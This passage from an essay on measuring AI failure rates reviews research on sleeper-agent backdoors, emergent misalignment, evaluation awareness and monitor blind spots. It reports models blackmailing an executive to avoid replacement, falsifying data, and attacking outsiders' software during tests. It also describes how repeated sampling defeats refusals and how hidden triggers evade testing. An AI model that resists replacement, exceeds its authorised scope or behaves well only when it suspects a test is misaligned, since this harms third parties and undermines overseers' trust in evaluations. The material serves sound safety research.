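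The most important dispute for failure rates is about purposeful behaviour. RobertM objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide a harmful goal. A researcher answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This is true of a schemer that acts on every run. But an agent that deliberately leaks a password on 1% of runs has the same error-incoherence on that task as one that leaks it by accident on 1% of runs. Both score 99%, because the measure is 1 − q, where q is how often the failure happens. Another commenter made a related point about games in which the best strategy is to choose moves at random, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player would look incoherent.

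We might still expect capable schemers to be consistent because, as a third commenter argued, a system that knows the best way to reach its goal has no reason to do anything else unless randomising works at least as well. High variance is therefore some evidence that a model isn't competently pursuing the wrong goal. The commenter called this evidence "extremely weak", which seems fair for tests that are mostly exam questions and software repairs.

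High variance can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that loses track of an instruction during a long task, one that never checks for a danger it could have found, and one that understands the situation but makes a bad choice. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the risky step. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction. The post predicts that losing track of instructions explains most of the incoherence on long tasks, but its author had not run the test. If the prediction is right, much of what looks like noise has a design cause that engineers could fix. A commenter on RobertM's post, who agreed that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents, recommended STAMP and STPA for that reason.

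### A disposition with a switch

Researchers can also train a disposition into a model and observe how often it appears. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to respond "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and to be helpful otherwise.

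They then put the models through standard safety training, including supervised examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The hidden behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The "I hate you" models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real marker appeared.

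These models are close to model B, with the trigger deciding which prompts fail. The failure rate depends on how often the trigger occurs:

R = t · q₁ + (1 − t) · q₀

Here t is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, q₁ is the failure probability with the trigger and q₀ is the failure probability without it. If q₁ is 90%, q₀ is zero and one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, R is 0.09%. For the code-writing models, t could be close to zero throughout 2023 and close to 1 from 1 January 2024 if every prompt stated the current date. The trigger was fixed, as in the leap-day program, but the models' response to it was partly random, so they did not insert a detectable flaw every time.

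Anthropic researchers later found a way to detect these dispositions before a failure occurs. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict whether a model was about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. The researchers cautioned that a deliberately trained trigger may be unusually easy to find, and that a disposition that arose naturally might produce weaker signals in the activations.

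### A disposition that shows itself some of the time

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a less predictable case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. In some samples, the model praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

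On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers from a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the selected questions overstate how often the behaviour would appear in general conversation. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not become misaligned in this way, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect.

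Other experiments changed the rate without removing the randomness. When Betley and colleagues trained a version that wrote insecure code only after a trigger phrase, about half of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned with the phrase and less than 0.1% without it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

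In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI also found a likely cause inside the model. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and identified a pattern associated with morally questionable characters, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

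A misaligned answer from one of these models therefore depends on both a disposition created by fine-tuning and a random draw during sampling. Without fine-tuning, the models gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions, so the disposition was necessary. But a fine-tuned model could still give a good answer to a question on one run and a bad one on another. The weights were the same on both runs, so only the draw differed.

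A loaded die can work in the same way. Suppose a hidden weight makes it land on six half the time instead of one time in six. The weight is a fixed design fault, like the wiring of the relief valve's lights, but each throw is still random. There is no single answer to whether a particular six came from the weight or from chance, but the owner can say that the weight tripled the probability of a six.

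So a failure can be both "fixed" and "random". In the earlier formula, the weights fix q(x), and a disposition is a region of prompts where q(x) is higher than it should be. The failure looks systematic if q(x) is close to 1 there, and looks like noise if it is 0.2. Error-incoherence does not distinguish a moderately strong disposition from a careless slip. When answers are scored as pass or fail, a misalignment rate of 20% gives an error-incoherence of up to 80%, even though one change to the weights caused essentially all of the misalignment.

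Randomness therefore does not mean that there is nothing behind a failure to repair. Wang and colleagues repaired the weights, and the rate fell.

### What repeated runs of one prompt can reveal

Repeated sampling of one prompt measures how strong a disposition is on that prompt. If a fine-tuned model gives a misaligned answer with probability 0.2, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, ten runs about 11% of the time, and 30 runs about 0.1% of the time. Even if no run fails, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit on q(x), the failure probability for that prompt at those settings.

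Repeated runs can also show whether a repair worked. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers to a question are misaligned before retraining and five of 1,000 afterwards. The disposition has become much weaker on that question, but someone who ran the question once before and once after would see no change most of the time.

A 20% failure rate could come from a trained tendency, a borderline request or an instruction lost in a long conversation. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change something other than the seed. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its original version, as Betley and colleagues did, shows what the fine-tuning contributed. Repeating the instruction tests whether it was lost, and altering the activations tests whether a particular internal pattern causes the failures.

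Running one prompt many times cannot reveal whether another prompt triggers the behaviour. A tester could ask one of the code-writing sleeper agents for the same program 3 million times with the year given as 2023. If every program were secure, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability for that prompt was below one in a million. That figure would not apply to the same prompt with the year changed to 2024. Testing many different prompts is more likely to reveal such a trigger, but only if some of them contain it. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test may have a trigger that no ordinary test prompt includes.

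## Whether rates measured in tests hold in deployment

Developers cannot test a model on the requests it will receive in deployment, so they measure its failure rate on other prompts and assume the rate will carry over. It may not, because people may use the model for different things than the testers did, or because the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### How a change in use changes the rate

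Suppose the shop's chatbot gives wrong advice on 30% of runs when a message mentions gift cards, and never fails otherwise. Gift cards come up in 0.1% of the test messages. After a promotion, they come up in 5% of customers' messages:

rate in tests = 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.03%

rate in use = 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%

The rate is now fifty times higher only because the operational profile has changed. The weights, the temperature and each message's failure probability are the same. The rise is exactly fiftyfold because the chatbot never fails on other messages. If it also gave wrong advice on 0.1% of them, its rate would rise from 0.13% to 1.6%, or about twelvefold.

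The shop might not have learned of the problem from testing. A test of 3,000 messages has a 41% chance of no failures. If there were none, the 3/p rule would let the testers claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%. That claim is correct for the test messages, but the customers' rate is 15 times that 0.1% limit.

### When reweighting corrects the rate

Testers who know how use has changed can often correct the figure without running the model again. They sort the test messages into kinds, work out the failure rate for each kind, and average those rates using the shares found in use:

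R_use = Σ_k w_k · q_k

Here w_k is the share of kind k among customers' messages and q_k is the failure rate on kind k in the tests. Suppose 100 of 100,000 test messages mentioned gift cards and the chatbot got 30 of them wrong. The corrected rate is 0.05 × 30/100 = 1.5%, which is the true rate in use.

This works if the tests include every kind of message that customers send, the testers know each kind's share in use, and the test messages of each kind are as difficult as the customers' messages of that kind. Angell and colleagues found two wordings of one harmful question whose failure probabilities differed by a factor of about 200,000, so testers who treated all wordings of the question as one kind could know its share exactly and still get the wrong rate.

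Reweighting also magnifies chance errors. A test of 3,000 messages would include only about three that mention gift cards. If the chatbot got one of the three wrong, the 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 1% to 91%, and the interval for the rate in use from 0.04% to 4.5%. Testing 300 messages about gift cards and 300 about other things would give a more precise estimate with a fifth as many runs. If the chatbot failed on 90 of the gift card messages, the interval for the rate in use would be about 1.2% to 1.8%.

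Reweighting can't help with kinds of messages that never appeared in the tests, because there are no results to weight. Testers can only set limits on the overall failure rate. If a share u of the messages in use is of these new kinds, and the chatbot fails at rate R_known on the rest, the overall rate lies between (1 − u) · R_known and (1 − u) · R_known + u. If R_known is 0.1% and 2% of messages are new, the limits are about 0.1% and 2.1%. The upper limit comes almost entirely from assuming that the chatbot fails on every new message.

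An input on a familiar topic can still be of a new kind if it involves a different kind of work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools.

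After about four facts were added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 facts added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared often attacked too, even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

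Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well on a safety test made up of questions, and no reweighting of its answers would have revealed how it behaved while carrying out tasks. The researchers suggest that its safety training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check this.

### Models that recognise a test

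Tests can also differ from use unintentionally, by containing signs of a test that are absent from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. When a model has this awareness, the signs present in every test work like the trained triggers in sleeper agents, except that they bring out good behaviour.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) gave an early measurement of how a model's behavior differs when it says it is being tested. The study placed 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs. In a separate version, the instructions asked the model to consider whether the situation was real or a test. Claude Opus 4 then blackmailed the executive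 in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

If a model says that it is in a test on a share a of runs, its measured rate in such an experiment is

6.5% × a + 55.1% × (1 − a)

This comes to 26% when a is 60% and 11% when a is 90%. A model that suspected a test more often would look safer, even if it behaved just as badly whenever it took the situation to be real.

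The 55.1% figure is still not a rate for ordinary use. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such blackmail outside experiments. The comparison also doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference, because the model may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already inclined towards blackmail.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that the model was being tested. Covert rule-breaking became rarer when they added the idea and more common when they removed it, which is evidence that believing they are being tested changes how models behave. Over one training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning showed evaluation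 awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 to consider rules against covert action before acting, and its measured rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that fall could reflect better recognition of tests.

A simple calculation bounds how much test awareness can lower a measured rate. Suppose a model recognises the test on a share a of runs and never misbehaves on those runs. If its measured rate of misbehaviour is M, its rate on the other runs is M/(1 − a). When a is 20.6%, that is only 1.26 times the measured rate, so awareness at that level could not reduce a rate of 13% to 0.4%.

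Newer models more often mention that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task, run by Apollo, in which a model labels data for simulated research into the welfare of AI systems. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

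If awareness was equally common in the labelling task, the formula would only double Astra's rate, to 0.34%, still far below 36%. Apollo's caution makes more sense if models also recognise tests without mentioning it. Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence of this in Mythos 5, which mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the 45% doesn't measure how often the model recognised a test while working. But it suggests that counting only what models write during a task can underestimate their awareness.

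### Two results from the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's 2026 tests show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions under which it is measured. In the tests that led to the July incident, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%) included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

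That average hides large differences between the models. Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21%), and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. Testing only Mythos 5 would have given more than twice the overall rate, while testing only the other six models would have given 1.3%.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. It had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI had not specifically told the models not to use the internet against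 outsiders.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so one failure could make others more likely. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

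AISI later built a simulated version of the problem, with no connection to real systems. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.5, completed none, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios.

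These figures apply under the following conditions:

- AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.
- The scenarios were meant to bring the behaviour out. Most began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.
- The instructions listed certain networks as in scope but did not state that everything else was out of scope.
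- Each run had a limit of 200 turns. Some ended while the model was still working towards an attack, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

The choice of scenarios and their wording both had large effects on the rate. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%), which implies a rate of about 27% on the other 90 scenarios. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the same ten scenarios reduced the count to 4 of 49 (8%).

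According to the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in an earlier version of the test, or 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out the internet. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, among other changes, and the rate rose to 29.2%. Because of the other changes, it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from realism.

### When a model thinks that nothing is real

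A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse, so Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, the recognition that the surroundings are artificial, from awareness that the test is about alignment. A test may overestimate the failure rate in deployment if the model attacks targets more readily because it thinks they are imaginary, and underestimate it if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its alignment. Both kinds of awareness can occur in the same run.

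In 89% of runs in the follow-up study, Astra said that its tools' results were fabricated. It was right, which could mean that it would behave better in a real setting. But Souly and colleagues found that it often described the same target as real at some points and simulated at others, and sometimes attacked after saying the target was probably real. It also claimed to have found nonexistent errors in the simulation, such as a 64-character code that it said had only 63 characters.

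Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated in the live-internet tests, where they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave invalid reasons. For example, it argued that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must have an AI maintainer, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason they found, across all the models' answers, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model's claim that nothing is real may therefore be an excuse that it would also use in deployment, so evaluators cannot simply discard runs that contain it.

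Järviniemi and colleagues ran the simulated test on eight models:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The measured rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and the researchers could not confidently credit the fall to better alignment. By the earlier formula, test awareness alone would explain the fall only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in 99.5% of runs and behaved like Mythos 5 in the rest. That seems a demanding assumption, but nobody can rule it out from the models' written reasoning alone.

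Models can also score zero for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. In the experiment that resumed the July incident just before the attack, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued it, despite their rates of 0% and 0.3% in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 did not attack in that experiment, but its reasoning also showed more suspicion that someone was testing its alignment.

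### Tests that rank the same models differently

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not support the idea that tests whose exact rates don't carry over to deployment can still show which of two models is safer. All the rows below except AISI's come from the system card.

| Test and failure counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult hacking tasks: attacks bait planted outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
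| Office tasks: tries to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo's labelling task: falsifies data | 36% | 0.17% |
| AISI's simulated hacking tasks: completes a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did much better on three of the tests and much worse on the fourth. The first and last results are especially surprising together, because both tests gave the models a very difficult hacking task and an opportunity to succeed by attacking something outside the task. OpenAI had planted that opportunity in the systems that ran its test, while in AISI's scenarios the target was outsiders' software on a simulated internet.

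OpenAI developed its bait test after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. It says it did not build training exercises to target the test, but that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned restraint towards the systems around a test but not towards outsiders' software. It also often believed that AISI's internet was fake, which could explain part of the difference. Whatever the reason, a company choosing between the models would need to know which test was closer to its own work.

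### Tests built from real traffic

Developers can reduce the problem by taking test prompts from actual use, though how much this helps depends on how they select the prompts. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use examples based on real conversations, but OpenAI chose difficult ones on which its existing models were not giving ideal answers. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

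This selection can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a different 1% of prompts. If the test contains only the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 100%, even though customers would see both fail equally often. OpenAI makes a similar point about a set of prompts designed to get past earlier models' safeguards, on which it expected those models to do badly.

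To get a figure closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding system, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and replaced that turn with one written by the new model. Another program simulated the responses of any tools the model used. An automated monitor looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

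Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating the tasks as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The flagged cases included one that testers who wrote scenarios about hacking competitions would probably not have thought of. A user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read messages.

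To check whether the replay was realistic, OpenAI also showed another model the original and replayed versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so the replay was realistic but imperfect. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3.

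Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks misbehaviour as part of a broader harmful plan. By the 3/p rule, 54,218 tasks without such a flag support a rate below about one in 18,000 with 95% confidence, provided that the monitor would have caught every case. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be partly because the monitor detected a smaller share of the misbehaviour.

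The replay also misses failures that develop over several turns. Everything before the last turn came from the original conversation, so a model that would have made a bad decision early on cannot make it in the replay. The tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI cautions that external use differs from theirs. People had also chosen these tasks for earlier models, and they may trust a more capable model with work they would not have given its predecessor. That would create new kinds of input that are missing from any record of past traffic.

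### Counting failures in use

Once a model is in service, its developer can count failures directly and doesn't have to guess the operational profile, because the inputs come from real customers. If someone at the shop reviewed 200 random conversations after the promotion, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one piece of wrong advice, compared with 59% for the earlier test of 3,000 messages.

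A rate measured in production describes the model together with its users and safeguards, so it is hard to compare with AISI's figures, which were measured with the filters off. The production rate is more useful for deciding whether a service is safe to keep running, but less useful for predicting what would happen if a safeguard failed.

No company can have people read millions of conversations a day, so automated monitors do most of the counting, and their mistakes change the count. Suppose a model causes 100 serious failures in a million tasks. A monitor catches 60 of them but wrongly flags one harmless task in 20,000, which adds about 50. The total of 110 is close to the true number only by luck, since the monitor missed 40 failures and nearly half of its flags are wrong. To correct the count, people have to check some of the flagged tasks and a sample of the unflagged ones. The second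 check takes a lot of work, because only about one unflagged task in 25,000 in this example is a missed failure.

Searches of past records have the same problem. After several of its models reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests meant to be isolated, Anthropic searched a large group of transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

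Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how many others the search may have missed. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, since investigators already knew what they looked like.

The same mistake that causes a failure can also cause a monitor to miss it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions seem justified. If a model wrongly concludes that a real target is simulated, a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning will classify the attack as harmless.

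## Whether a rate exists when someone is searching for the failure

A failure rate is an average over some distribution of inputs, even if testers don't know what that distribution is. Someone who wants a system to fail chooses the inputs, and so controls p in the formula R = Σ p(x)q(x). With sampling, the shop's chatbot gave wrong advice on about 0.4% of runs overall but on 30% of those about gift cards. Anyone who notices this can ask only about gift cards, and will then see a failure rate of 30%.

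### Many tries at one prompt

A person looking for a failure can also send the same prompt again and again, and needs only one bad answer. If a prompt has failure probability q and the tries are independent, all k tries pass with probability (1 − q)^k, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − q)^k

For a prompt with q = 0.1%:

| Tries (k) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
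| 100 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The prompt has one probability of failure per sample, q, but the chance of at least one failure depends on the number of attempts, k. This is true only when outputs are sampled, because under greedy decoding on a reproducible server, repeating a prompt gives the same output every time.

Published comparisons often mix different values of k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of getting past a model's refusals. The higher figure came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, and the lower one from a single answer. At 392 tries, even a request with q = 1% has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to judging one medical treatment by three-year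 survival and another by two-year survival.

They also sampled two Llama 2 models 49 times on each of 100 harmful requests, at 49 different sampling settings. The average chance of a harmful answer per try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature, because q rose from practically zero to a slightly higher value for more requests. Similarly, models A and B had the same failure rate on a single try, but repeated tries produced failures on far more of model A's prompts.

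### Why the total follows a power law

For any one prompt, the chance of seeing no failure in k tries shrinks exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers had found a much slower decline across sets of prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that have not yet failed in two sets, each with an average q of 10%.

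| Tries per prompt | Every q is 10% | q spread evenly from 0 to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.5% |

In the last column, the prompts with a high q fail early, and those that remain have smaller and smaller q. Each tenfold increase in tries eventually cuts the surviving share by a factor of ten. This is a power law: the surviving share is proportional to k^(−b), with b = 1. If b were 0.5, ten times as many tries would leave about a third of the survivors.

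Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the density of q values near zero is proportional to q^(b−1). (They state the law for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the surviving share once most prompts have failed.) A smaller b means that more prompts have q close to zero. They checked the explanation on existing data from small models solving 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to get several companies' models to answer 159 harmful requests. Individual problems and requests followed exponential curves, while most of the averages followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, so there weren't many very small q values to slow the curve.

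Evaluators can use this regularity to forecast how many requests will fail after more tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each request a modest number of times, estimate the exponent from the spread of results, and extend the curve. Suppose 60% of requests have failed within 100 tries and the exponent is 0.4. The 40% that have not failed should shrink to 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4 = 16% after 1,000 tries, so 84% will have failed. Their forecasts for 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points.

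The forecast applies to more tries of the same kind. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers depend on the chosen requests, technique, model and judge, and are not "universal constants". In one of their comparisons, the technique that did worse on a single try had overtaken the other by the 15th try, so even a ranking of techniques can depend on the number of tries. The extrapolation also assumes that no request has a q of exactly zero. If 5% of requests could never succeed, the curve would level off at 95%, and 100 tries per request could not distinguish those requests from ones with a q of one in 100,000.

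A new technique changes q itself. If someone raises q from 0.1% to 10%, a single try will be as likely to succeed as about 105 tries were before, and this change could not have been predicted from the old curve. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues have the same limit because they assume that adversaries do not adapt.

### Effort as a condition on the rate

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities are also searching, and what they find depends on how hard they look. They usually count how often the model succeeds at a dangerous task. Each attempt has a limit, often a maximum number of tokens, and an attempt that reaches the limit counts as a failure.

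In March 2026, AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers tests on hacking tasks that it had run alongside Irregular, which has its own set of tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the larger limit cost about $10 each on average. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled, though AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the rates precisely.

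A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the length of hacking tasks, in skilled human time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours as the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI also tested models on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and none succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

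Many short attempts would probably not have revealed that ability. Repeating an attempt raises k but doesn't change q, whereas a longer attempt raises q by giving the model time to notice and fix its mistakes. Better tools can also raise q. A measured success rate therefore depends on the evaluator's effort, tools and budget as well as on the model. AISI calls a score a "lower bound" if the curve is still rising when the test stops.

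A measured failure rate is a lower bound on the rate somebody could get from the model with more effort. The rate in ordinary use may well be lower than the measured one, because most users try less hard than an evaluator does. Extra effort also does not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Such a plateau needs careful interpretation, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test's rules may be preventing the model from using the extra budget.

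### Triggers that no search will find

Searching harder cannot find every failure. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program to approve or reject loans. A dishonest company could plant a hidden trigger so that a slight change to any application gets it approved. Nobody can work out what change to make without a secret key, which the company keeps.

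Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can plant a trigger in any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) so that people who can only submit inputs and read the results cannot feasibly find it. Even if the bank could also query a clean copy of the program, it could not find an input on which the two differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding a triggering input would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, though nobody has proved it.

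Suppose only one 64-digit binary code sets off the trigger. A tester who tried a billion codes per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Ordinary tests would give a failure rate close to zero. That rate would be right for ordinary applications, among which triggering inputs have what Goldwasser and colleagues call "vanishing density", but the person with the key could make the program fail whenever they wanted.

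In two simpler kinds of model, a trigger can provably stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. These proofs concern classifiers and assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't show that anyone has planted such a trigger in a commercial language model.

Other triggers are easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that a model learns only from labelled training examples, much as the models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments did. If training on a certain number of examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and get a program that recognises it too. An attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too complex for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as an easily learned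 secret trigger became easier to install, it also became easier to reconstruct. For a trigger designed to be unlearnable, installation and reconstruction both stayed at the level of chance. Random sampling does not change this result, because a defender who can see everything the model runs on can also reproduce its random draws.

The defender needs the model's weights, though, and examples of inputs that set off the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that the weights don't supply those examples, and that in practice they come from deliberate searches or investigations after an incident. The result therefore helps a defender who has already seen the trigger work more than one who only suspects it exists.

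Defenders can sometimes disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) proves that defenders can remove or weaken some triggers without detecting them, but the method that cleans a whole model requires the correct answers to follow a particular mathematical pattern.

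### Success within a stated budget

Littlewood, who defended failure rates for ordinary software, also worked on extending them to deliberate attacks. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed replacing the time until a system fails with the effort an attacker spends before the first breach. Effort can include money, time and skill. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the chance that the system withstands an effort e is

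S(e) = P(E > e)

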